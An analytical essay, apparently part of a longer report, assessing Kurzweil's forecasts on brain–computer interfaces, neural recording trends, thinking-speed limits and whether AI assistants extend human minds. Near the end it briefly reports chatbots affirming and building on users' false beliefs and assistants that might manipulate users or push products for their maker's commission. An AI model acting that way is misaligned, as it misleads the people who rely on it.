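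Altman's essay correctly predicted that 2026 would bring systems capable of novel insights, which counts against the idea that we are past a horizon beyond which nobody can see. Clark quoted Vinge's statement that our models must be discarded, but then presented an economic model of 2030. On Vinge's reading, the singularity has not begun yet, so both men are wrong for now. They would be right if skilled forecasters' predictions for the following year became no better than guesses in many fields, with errors in both directions.

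Clark's claim is stronger under his own looser definition, that progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the proof that Claude had worked out, and mathematicians will probably need years to absorb the October papers. But they may catch up. According to Defector, people soon cut the Riemann code to 300,000 lines, and some Fields Medal-winning mathematicians are beginning to understand the argument. For Clark to be right about science as a whole, laboratories would have to make similarly fast progress, such as a severalfold rise in the number of new drugs that succeed in trials each year.

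The speakers who said the singularity is here are wrong by Kurzweil's definition, because people have not merged with their machines. Altman himself placed most of the merger in the future in his essay. He suggested that high-bandwidth brain–computer interfaces might exist by 2035, and that at least some people would then probably decide to "plug in".

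## The forecast that brains will be connected to AI in the 2030s

The singularity that Kurzweil forecasts for 2045 requires people to merge with their machines, so it depends on brain–computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it. He expects these devices to connect human thinking to AI in the 2030s. Some paralysed people already control computers through implants, but these implants do far less than he describes.

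### What Kurzweil expects

Kurzweil predicts that tiny robots will enter the brain through its capillaries, the narrowest blood vessels, and connect the neocortex to computers in the cloud. The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, where most higher-level thinking happens. Kurzweil compared this to a phone that becomes far more capable by going online in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an interview with the writer Martin Ford. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him as saying that natural and cybernetic intelligence are "all going to be rolled into one". Ideas from the extra cortex would feel like a person's own, unlike answers from a chatbot.

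His description of the robots has varied. In his 2005 book they were about the size of blood cells. According to Miles's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*, he has also proposed making them from strands of DNA, and said the robots would let people send photos straight to the brain and back up their memories. PC Gamer quotes him calling them "the size of molecules", but a device that small could hardly hold a sensor, a transmitter and a power source. Blood-cell size is more plausible. A red blood cell takes up about 90 cubic micrometres, so 16 billion such robots, one for each neuron in the human cortex, would fill less than two cubic centimetres.

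The robots would have to reach the right places without damaging the brain, record the activity of many neurons and send usable signals back. They would also need power and a fast connection to the outside, and the brain would have to learn to use the signals it received. At a billionth of a watt each, the 16 billion robots would use 16 watts in total, nearly doubling the heat the brain produces. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, which comes to 160 gigabits a second for the whole cortex. A thousand neurons would need only 10 kilobits a second, which a small wireless implant can easily send. Power and data rate are therefore serious obstacles to linking the whole cortex, but not to linking a small number of its neurons.

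### What implants can do now

On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Musk founded in 2016. According to Vance's *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. When Arbaugh intends to move a cursor, the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons and software turns it into a command.

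Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a summary of Neuralink's announcements updated on 30 October 2026, says 21 people had the company's brain implant by late January. No regulator had approved it for general use. According to Neuralink, an able-bodied person using a mouse transmits an average of 8 to 10 bits a second. Several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 bits a second in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stood for letters.

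The table compares these figures with results from other groups, mostly from published trials.

| Device | Electrodes | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, threads in the cortex | 1,024 | 21 by January 2026 | over 10 bits a second with a cursor, 40 words a minute typed |
| Stanford speech implant, in the cortex | 128 in use | 1, reported in 2023 | 62 words a minute, about a quarter of them wrong |
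| UC Davis speech implant, in the cortex | 256 | 1, reported in 2024 | about 32 words a minute, over 97% of them right |
| Synchron, inside a vein | 16 | 10 by 2025 | clicks and menu choices |
| NEO, a Chinese implant outside the brain's membrane | 8 | about 30 by 2025 | gripping objects with a powered glove |

Paradromics, another American company, briefly placed its 421-electrode device in a person during surgery in 2025, and US regulators approved a longer speech trial that November.

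More electrodes don't automatically make an interface faster. Stanford's implant had an eighth as many electrodes as Neuralink's, but it decoded words faster than Neuralink's participants typed them, because it recorded from an area that controls the mouth and the participant only had to try to speak. Its 62 words a minute is still well below the 160 that Zheng and Meister give as a comfortable pace for a spoken presentation.

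Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled out of place after the operation. Neuralink changed its methods, and the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. The company says it has recorded no serious harm from the device. In July 2026 it showed a participant steering an electric wheelchair by thought. However, 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company, says wide medical use still requires fuller evidence of safety, stability and effectiveness. Eighteen of the 21 participants have had their implants for less than two years. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person has much less to gain from the operation.

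Kurzweil wrote in his 2024 book that within the coming decade simple brain–computer interfaces would affect daily life much as smartphones do. If that means a billion users by mid-2034, the number of people with implants would have to double about every four months from Neuralink's 21. Neuralink's total grew almost that fast, from three at the end of 2024 to 21 thirteen months later. But a few surgical teams can treat that many patients, so this growth is very weak evidence about whether the company could reach millions. Headsets that record brain activity from outside the skull could spread faster, though they pick up much blurrier signals.

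### Routes that avoid open brain surgery

Musk wants to simplify the operation. According to *Elon Musk* in Becker's Hospital Review, he planned to start high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026. The threads would pass through the brain's outer membrane, so surgeons would no longer have to remove it, but the robot would still need a hole in the skull.

Synchron's device reaches the human brain through a blood vessel. A doctor guides it up through the jugular vein in the neck to a vein beside the motor cortex, where it opens like a stent. That vein is one of the largest in the head, not a capillary. Because its wall separates the electrodes from the neurons, the electrodes record the combined activity of many cells.

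A study in mice, published in *Nature Biotechnology* in November 2025, came much closer to Kurzweil's idea. Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into the blood. Immune cells naturally travel to inflamed tissue. The injected cells carried the devices across the blood–brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain, to an area the researchers had inflamed. Near-infrared light from outside the head then powered the devices, which stimulated nearby neurons.

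The experiment makes the first step of Kurzweil's forecast more credible, because it got working electronics into a brain through the bloodstream. But the devices could not record from neurons or exchange data with a computer. They also went to inflamed tissue, and inflaming a healthy neocortex to guide them there would be unacceptable. Human skulls are much thicker than mouse skulls, so less of the light would get through.

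Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded, aims to replace electrodes with molecules that interact with neurons and to communicate with them by methods such as ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain without wires. It announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. The company had a research plan but no finished device when it launched.

### Sending signals into the brain

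Sending useful information into the brain has proved harder than reading from it. The main success is the cochlear implant, which about a million people have received. It stimulates the nerve from the ear with around twenty electrodes, and many users can follow speech after months of practice. The brain can evidently learn to interpret a crude signal. But the implant uses a nerve that already carries sound, and neuroscientists know of no similar pathway for sending complete thoughts.

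In a trial published in October 2025, Science Corporation's retinal implant gave 26 of 32 people with a form of macular degeneration a clinically meaningful improvement in vision after a year. The restored vision is coarse because the implant has only 378 light-powered pixels, compared with about a million fibres in the optic nerve. Still, the result makes Zheng and Meister's 2024 assessment look too pessimistic. They wrote that, after decades of work on electrodes in the eye, every patient was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business.

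Electrodes in the cortex have produced simpler sensations. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites an experiment in which artificial touch helped a person control a robotic arm. *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* reports a 2014 experiment that sent a word into a brain without surgery. The sender, in India, produced brain signals that encoded the word "hola" as 20 bits, repeated seven times to guard against errors. In France, a robot delivered magnetic pulses to the receiver's head, each of which either made the receiver see a flash of light or did not. A program decoded the word from the reported flashes. The receiver saw flashes but never experienced the word itself, so this was very different from having a new thought.

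Skills would be harder to send. Jiang points out that a pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice, so copying it into someone else would not make them a pianist. He expects stimulation to speed up learning without replacing it. Kurzweil's forecast depends mostly on transferring ideas and knowledge rather than physical skills, and Jiang leaves open whether that is possible. Backing up memories would require another technology. Neuroscientists generally think the brain stores memories in the strengths of its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while electrodes record only current activity.

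### The trend in recorded neurons

Kurzweil bases his dates for AI on the price of computing, but connecting brains to AI depends on other technologies, which have improved more slowly. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, gives their exact estimate as 7.4 years, based on 56 studies. Stevenson and Kording expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and this has largely come true.

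To get from 1,000 neurons to the 16 billion of the human cortex would take

log₂(16,000,000,000 / 1,000) ≈ 24 doublings

At 7.4 years each, that is about 177 years.

The trend has probably sped up. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives a doubling time of about seven years in its text, but xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reports that Stevenson had revised the figure to six. xcorr got 4.5 years with a model that gives more weight to recent recordings, and 3.6 years and falling with one that lets the doubling time shrink. Stevenson then reanalysed the data and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions. The table starts from 1,000 neurons at the end of 2026 and keeps each doubling time constant.

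| Doubling time | Neurons by the end of 2039 | Years to 1 million | Years to 16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | 3,400 | 74 | 177 |
| 6 years | 4,500 | 60 | 144 |
| 4.5 years | 7,400 | 45 | 108 |
| 3.6 years | 12,000 | 36 | 86 |

If the doubling time keeps shrinking, as in xcorr's last model, electrodes would record from a million neurons by 2045, still only one in 16,000 of those in the cortex.

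*Grand challenges for systems neuroscience* says the newest methods can sample tens of thousands of neurons at once in rodents. Starting from 20,000 neurons instead of 1,000 would save a little over four doublings, or 32 years at the original pace.

Imaging neurons with light has progressed much faster than recording with electrodes. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) describes a recording of a million neurons in a mouse, about a tenth of its cortex. According to xcorr, the number of neurons imaged doubles in slightly less than two years. Fourteen doublings from a million in 2021 would reach 16 billion by about 2049, a little later than Kurzweil's date. However, researchers usually need a window in the animal's skull and chemical indicators that make active neurons glow. The glow changes too slowly to show exactly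 when each neuron fires, and light scatters in deeper tissue, so imaging a person's whole cortex would be much harder.

These trends don't rule out Kurzweil's robots, because a robot that carried its own sensor to each neuron would be a break with earlier methods. For the same reason, the trends don't show when such robots might arrive. Nobody has built one, so there is no record of progress to extrapolate.

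A useful link may also need far fewer than 16 billion neurons. Musacchio explains that when Stevenson and Kording used some neurons to predict the activity of others, each tenfold increase in the number recorded improved accuracy by the same amount. Neurons that control movement also tend to act together, so a sample of them reveals much of what the rest are doing. This is why 128 electrodes can be enough to decode speech.

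Kurzweil's extra cortex is much more ambitious, and the closest natural comparison may be the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that lets the two halves of the brain work as what feels like one mind. If an outside cortex needed a connection that large, getting there would take nearly 18 doublings, or 63 years even at a doubling time of 3.6 years. The brain may have more fibres than it needs, though, and nobody knows how few would be enough.

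### Ten bits a second

A much faster connection might not make people think or communicate much faster. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An advanced typist writes 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, which gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

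The figures are similar for tasks that involve hardly any movement. A memory champion who memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The senses gather roughly a billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly all of this information before it can affect what a person does.

Musk has said he wants Neuralink to solve a "bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister call the belief behind this the "Musk illusion", in which people feel as if they could think a thousand things at once because they could think any one of them in the next second. The pair predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that he could just use a telephone instead. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador agrees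 that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit that neural engineering may be unable to bypass.

Neuralink's results so far fit this prediction. Its fastest participants control a cursor about as quickly as people with a mouse, at around 10 bits a second. Typing 40 words a minute is only 3.3 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's method, so typing speed could improve. But a healthy person who types quickly would gain little from an implant that only matched their hands.

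The figure of 10 bits a second depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites estimates for speech of 39 bits a second measured by sounds and about 13 measured by words. Zheng and Meister's list includes tasks that reach 30 to 50 bits a second. A cap of 50 would still be far below the millionfold gain that Kurzweil forecasts.

A better objection is that the estimate leaves out unconscious processes. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that including activities such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025). Angle calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing just the rough position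 of 14 groups of joints ten times a second takes 465 bits a second.

Angle runs Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in fast interfaces, but he is right that a slow message can require a detailed recording. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the number is only a few characters. He also argues that experience is richer than the decisions it leads to. A blind person who hears a computer describe their child's face gets the useful information, but doesn't see the child. These are good reasons to build better implants for people who have lost sight or movement, but they don't show that a better implant would speed up anyone's reasoning.

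Jiang also raises the possibility that the brain contains a faster stream of plans and ideas, which nobody has measured because all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies. But decoding more of this stream wouldn't necessarily let people communicate faster, because the brain prepares many words and actions that it then rejects, and the user would have to choose which of them to send. A Stanford group addressed this problem in 2025, when it decoded words that participants only imagined saying. To keep the decoder from broadcasting private thoughts, the group tested a password that participants could think of to switch it on.

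Kurzweil could answer that the limit applies to the biological brain, and that he wants to add more cortex outside it. The added cortex could think at machine speed and send back only its conclusions. But if the person takes in those conclusions at 10 or even 50 bits a second, the experience would be much like reading a chatbot's answers. For the outside thinking to feel like their own, it would have to become part of the process that produces conscious thought, and Zheng and Meister say that nobody knows why that process handles only one thing at a time. The estimate doesn't prove that a merger is impossible, but it is strong evidence that a wider channel alone would not produce one.

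A limit of 10 bits a second also matters less when the machine receiving the instructions is capable. A fast typist can enter a ten-word instruction, which contains about 50 bits, in five seconds, and it can start an AI agent on work that would take a person a day. Better AI can do more with the same instruction without any change to the brain.

### Whether AI could speed up the research

AI already improves brain-computer interfaces. Speech implants use neural networks to interpret recordings of brain activity and language models to pick the most likely words, so better software can improve their performance without new electrodes. AI could also help design the devices and separate the signals of neurons that fire at the same time.

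Testing in people is harder to speed up. Neuralink took about eight years to reach its first human patient, and almost three years later its device was still experimental. If a new kind of interface needed eight years of laboratory work and six years of trials, AI that made the laboratory work ten times faster would cut the total from 14 years to just under seven, six of them spent on trials. Regulators would probably ask for longer trials of a device meant for healthy people. A simulation might predict how brain tissue reacts to millions of foreign objects over ten years, but researchers would still have to check the prediction in real brains.

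For ordinary people to have Kurzweil's link by the end of 2039, six years of trials would have to begin by early 2034. The devices that travelled through the blood of mice can't yet record from a single neuron. Better implants for paralysed people and some less invasive implants look likely in the 2030s, but a neocortex that works as one with the cloud looks very unlikely by then on any trend scientists have measured.

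The best remaining case for the date is that superhuman AI arrives around 2030 and invents methods nobody has thought of. That could happen, but it would result more from Good's intelligence explosion than from the steady exponential growth Kurzweil expects. Machines would also have far surpassed people before the merger began.

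## Whether AI tools already extend the mind

Kurzweil thinks people have begun to merge with machines without implants. In the March 2025 talk included in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that AI was "already extending our brains" and that almost everyone in the audience carried a phone that did this. If he is right, the brain interfaces he expects in the 2030s would only speed up something people already do. But in October 2024 he told Diamandis that using a language model still feels like dealing with "somebody else". Philosophers have argued for almost thirty years about when a tool becomes part of a mind, and their criteria can be used to test his claim.

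### Otto's notebook

According to the extended mind thesis, a tool outside the skull can be part of a person's mind if it plays the right role. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued for this in two steps, starting with thinking and going on to beliefs. (Andy Clark is not the Jack Clark who co-founded Anthropic.)

Clark and Chalmers use the example of the video game Tetris, in which players judge whether a falling shape will fit into a gap. Turning the shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000, so players often press the button to see whether the shape fits. They then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the button does. If the implant's work counts as part of the player's thinking, they see no good reason to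 exclude the button's just because it happens outside the skull. Philosophers call this the parity principle, which holds that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should call it thinking wherever it happens.

The argument about beliefs, which the philosopher Brie Gertler considers the more contentious, compares two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, so he looks up the address. The argument runs as follows:

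1. Stored information counts as a belief because of how it guides a person's actions, not because of where it is.
2. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it.
3. The notebook guides Otto's actions in the same way that memory guides Inga's.
4. So Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, and part of his belief was on paper.

The usual reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer that we could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory, and that in both cases this adds a needless step to the explanation. They also argue that someone with a poor link between her memory and the rest of her brain would still have beliefs, as long as she could retrieve them without a struggle. A limit of 10 bits a second therefore doesn't rule out an extended mind in their sense. But they accept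 that conscious experience may depend on the brain alone, and Kurzweil wants the machine's ideas to feel like the user's own.

Clark and Chalmers don't think every useful tool qualifies. They list four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts on a matter covered by the notebook without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why he wrote it down.

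They were unsure whether the fourth was necessary, since people can pick up beliefs without noticing. *Memento's Revenge*, Andy Clark's later defence of the thesis, lists only the other three.

### Connected to a mind or part of it

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that a tool can be connected to a mind without being part of it. They joke that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil can think that 2 + 2 = 4 if a mathematician is using it. Nerve cells connect to muscles and make them contract, but they aren't part of the muscles. Showing that a tool is part of a mind requires an account of what makes a process mental. They propose that mental processes must involve representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because people have agreed on how to read it.

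Clark replies by imagining Martians whose brains store memories as pictures of printed words. Those words would also get their meaning from convention, yet we would surely call the pictures memories. This answers the point about meaning well. The charge about connection is also weaker against Otto's case than it looks, because the argument about Otto depends on what the notebook does for him, not only on his carrying it everywhere. The charge is much stronger against Kurzweil's remark about phones, because the fact that people always have a device with them does not show that it is part of their minds.

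Adams and Aizawa also pointed out that brains could process language, recognize faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while consumer electronics could not. They took this as a sign that brains and electronics handle information differently. That evidence is now out of date because machines can do all three, though machines may still work very differently from brains. A tool that can reason also raises a new problem for the thesis, because if it does its own thinking, it may be more like a second thinker than part of the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person can hold some of your beliefs, as in a very interdependent couple, but they treat this as unusual.

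In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), the philosopher Robert Rupert argues that the evidence shows only that thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings. Similarly, nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. If heavy dependence explains the evidence as well as an extended mind does, Rupert prefers it because it requires less change to existing theories.

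He also presents a dilemma about past acceptance. If it isn't required, anyone with a phone already "believes" every listed number, an absurd result, because directory assistance is easy to reach and callers automatically believe the number they hear. Requiring past acceptance avoids this result but again gives the person's conscious mind a special status, which the thesis was meant to deny.

AI makes the dilemma worse because an assistant can answer a practically unlimited number of questions. Without the requirement, a user who trusted it enough would already believe all of its answers, even to questions nobody has asked. The dispute matters less for forecasting than one might expect, though, because Rupert and Clark would both predict that people do better with a good tool and are worse off when they lose it.

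### An assistant with memory

An AI assistant with memory keeps notes on what its user has told it and also writes new answers. The notes are much more like Otto's notebook than the answers are.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Assistant's notes about its user | Assistant's new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly used | yes | by heavy users | by heavy users |
| Easy to reach | yes | usually | yes |
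| Automatically trusted | yes | often | only by incautious users |
| Accepted in the past | yes | if the user supplied them | no |

Most people don't yet use AI constantly enough for it to extend their minds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 31% of adults said they interact with AI several times a day. Otto consults his notebook more often than that, before almost every action it could inform.

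Access to information stored in an AI tool is easy but not always reliable. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using a database of 58 of his publications, almost a million words. A program finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and sends them to a GPT model with the question. The chatbot could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the database stored the text as single paragraphs, but when it stored longer sections, the search missed the information, which was still there. An assistant that searches its notes this way can likewise miss something the user told it.

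Smart and colleagues concluded that the language model itself did not count as an extended system. They worried, among other things, that a separate program, not the model, decided when to consult the database. A user with an AI assistant is in a similar position, because the assistant's software may choose which notes to use without telling the user. Otto, by contrast, chooses when to open his notebook and which page to read.

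Automatic trust is the hardest condition to meet. Clark himself wrote that Google on a mobile phone would fail it. Margondai and colleagues argue that a language model also fails this condition when people use the model well, since they should check what it tells them. They conclude that such a model is "consulted, not extended" by the classical conditions. They cite an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. So the people who come closest to meeting this condition may be the ones who use AI worst. But trust can reasonably vary by subject. Someone who has found an assistant reliable at spelling for years has no reason to check every word, but should still check its medical advice.

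New answers can't meet the requirement of past acceptance, because the user has never seen them before. When an assistant finishes a sentence, it may supply a thought the writer had not yet formed, which the writer then adopts or rejects. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the word "midtended" for this hybrid, which lies between carrying out one's own intention and using an external extension of oneself. The term describes much everyday use of AI better than "extended memory" does.

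Unlike a notebook, an AI assistant can also respond to an unfinished idea and adapt to its user. In a 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Andy Clark argued that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) goes further and gives three criteria for when AI becomes part of a user's mind: the user and the AI must adapt to each other, the AI must do the same job as the mental process it takes over, and each must causally affect the other. Unlike a requirement of automatic trust, these criteria allow the user to keep checking the AI's answers. But two close colleagues also adapt to and affect each other, so it is mainly the same-job requirement that distinguishes part of a mind from a collaborator, and AI is often most useful for jobs its user could not do at all.

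Adapting to the user can also do harm. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) discusses chatbots that affirm and build on a user's false beliefs, and treats the resulting delusions as shared between the person and the machine. Unlike a notebook, which can only preserve a false belief, a chatbot can also supply new arguments for it. According to Margondai and colleagues, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold warned in 2019 that such "AI extenders" could weaken people's abilities, make them dependent or manipulate them. For example, an assistant might recommend a product because the assistant's maker earns a commission.

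Clark and Chalmers answered the worry about tampering by noting that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too, so the mere possibility doesn't rule out a belief. This reply works for a notebook that someone might steal one day, but less well for an assistant whose maker can alter the underlying model for millions of users at once as part of normal business. If the assistant is part of its users' minds, such changes need a stronger justification than an ordinary software update. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* quotes Chalmers's remark that stealing a phone would be more like assault than theft. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that restricting an AI system people use to reason requires similar justification, even if the system only supports their thinking.

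A person who relies on an AI assistant to remember appointments, names and past decisions has a fairly good claim to an extended memory. The claim to an extended mind is much weaker for the new answers the assistant generates, which make AI more powerful than a notebook.

### Performance with the tool and after it is gone

Clark and Chalmers expected people to do worse when they lost a tool that was part of their thinking, just as they would if they lost part of the brain. So a return to their earlier level is not evidence that the tool harmed them. To establish harm, researchers have to show that people end up doing worse than if they had never had the tool.

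The largest body of evidence on performance with the tool is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues summarize. It combined 106 experiments and measured differences in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two working alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
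| The same, when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

An effect of 0.64 would put the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people without it, if scores follow a bell curve. But when the AI was better at the task than the person, adding the person made the result worse. The results varied widely, and most of the experiments used fairly simple systems from before today's language models, so the exact figures may not apply now.

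A trial with GPT-4 found a similar pattern. Doctors who could use the model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who could not, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access to it gained little of its advantage.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is a reason to be wary of reports that AI has extended people's minds.

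The best-known experiment on the effects of relying on AI is a 2025 study at MIT by Kosmyna and colleagues. They recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people who wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or without help. Those who used the language model had the least connected activity across brain areas and felt the least ownership of their essays. In the first session, 83% of them could not accurately quote from what they had just written.

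This is weak evidence of lasting harm. Brain activity should fall when a machine does part of the work, and forgetting a sentence that is still on the screen is not necessarily a loss, any more than it is for Otto to forget what is in his notebook. A final session was more relevant because people who had used the language model had to write without it, but it had only 18 participants, including some who instead switched from writing unaided to using the model. A 2026 critique by Kohrs and colleagues also found problems in the study's analysis and reporting.

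Bastani and colleagues tested retained skill more directly, in a field experiment at a high school in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers, and some without AI. Both chatbots improved performance during practice. All students then took an exam without AI, and those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without one. Students who had used the version with hints largely avoided this loss. This is better evidence than the brain recordings because it includes a comparison group that practised without AI. It also suggests that the harm depends on the tool's design. But the students were still learning the skill, so the experiment can't show whether adults lose skills they already have.

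Evidence on experienced adults comes mainly from medicine. In one study, 19 endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before it became routine, and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, and patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds. Other measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

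The evidence on earlier tools is mostly more reassuring. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' skills. A third, of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, found that those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although cognitive decline may itself lead people to stop using technology. AI could have different effects because it can do reasoning and writing as well as arithmetic. The evidence so far suggests that people learn less from an exercise when they let AI do it for them, but it does not show that using AI makes people less intelligent in general.

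### What panelists expect

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how AI would change people's abilities in the United States over the next 20 years. About 73% of experts and 70% of superforecasters thought it would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. Among experts, 58% expected people to get better at making difficult decisions. The public was almost evenly divided, with 37% expecting people to get better at this and 39% worse. Majorities of experts (68%), the public (67%) and superforecasters (51%) thought people would become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

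These percentages show how many people expect an improvement, not how large they think it will be. Someone who expects AI to help people solve slightly harder problems gives the same answer as someone who expects a millionfold gain. The results also don't show whether the panelists were thinking of what people could do with AI or what they could do on their own, the difference that mattered in the Turkish school.

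### From an extended mind to a more intelligent one

Even an assistant that met all of Clark and Chalmers's conditions would not support Kurzweil's forecast of a millionfold gain, because their thesis concerns where thinking happens, not how good it is. Otto's notebook extends his mind, but it only restores an ability that Inga has without a notebook.

Counting everything an AI does for its user as the user's own intelligence would make the forecast easy to meet, but it would credit the user with too much. The director of a laboratory with a thousand researchers isn't a thousand times more intelligent than a scientist who works alone. The researchers' discoveries are mostly things the director has never thought about and could not explain without their help. Work that an AI agent does unsupervised is much closer to this than to Otto's notebook. As AI becomes better than people at more kinds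 of work, improvements in what a person and an AI achieve together will come mainly from the AI.

Kurzweil's solution is a connection so seamless that people could not tell the AI's answers from their own thoughts. That would satisfy the condition of automatic trust, because nobody could treat the AI's answers more cautiously than their own memories. But such caution is the main protection people now have against an assistant's mistakes and its maker's interests. Without it, a false claim or a paid recommendation would seem like something the user already knew.
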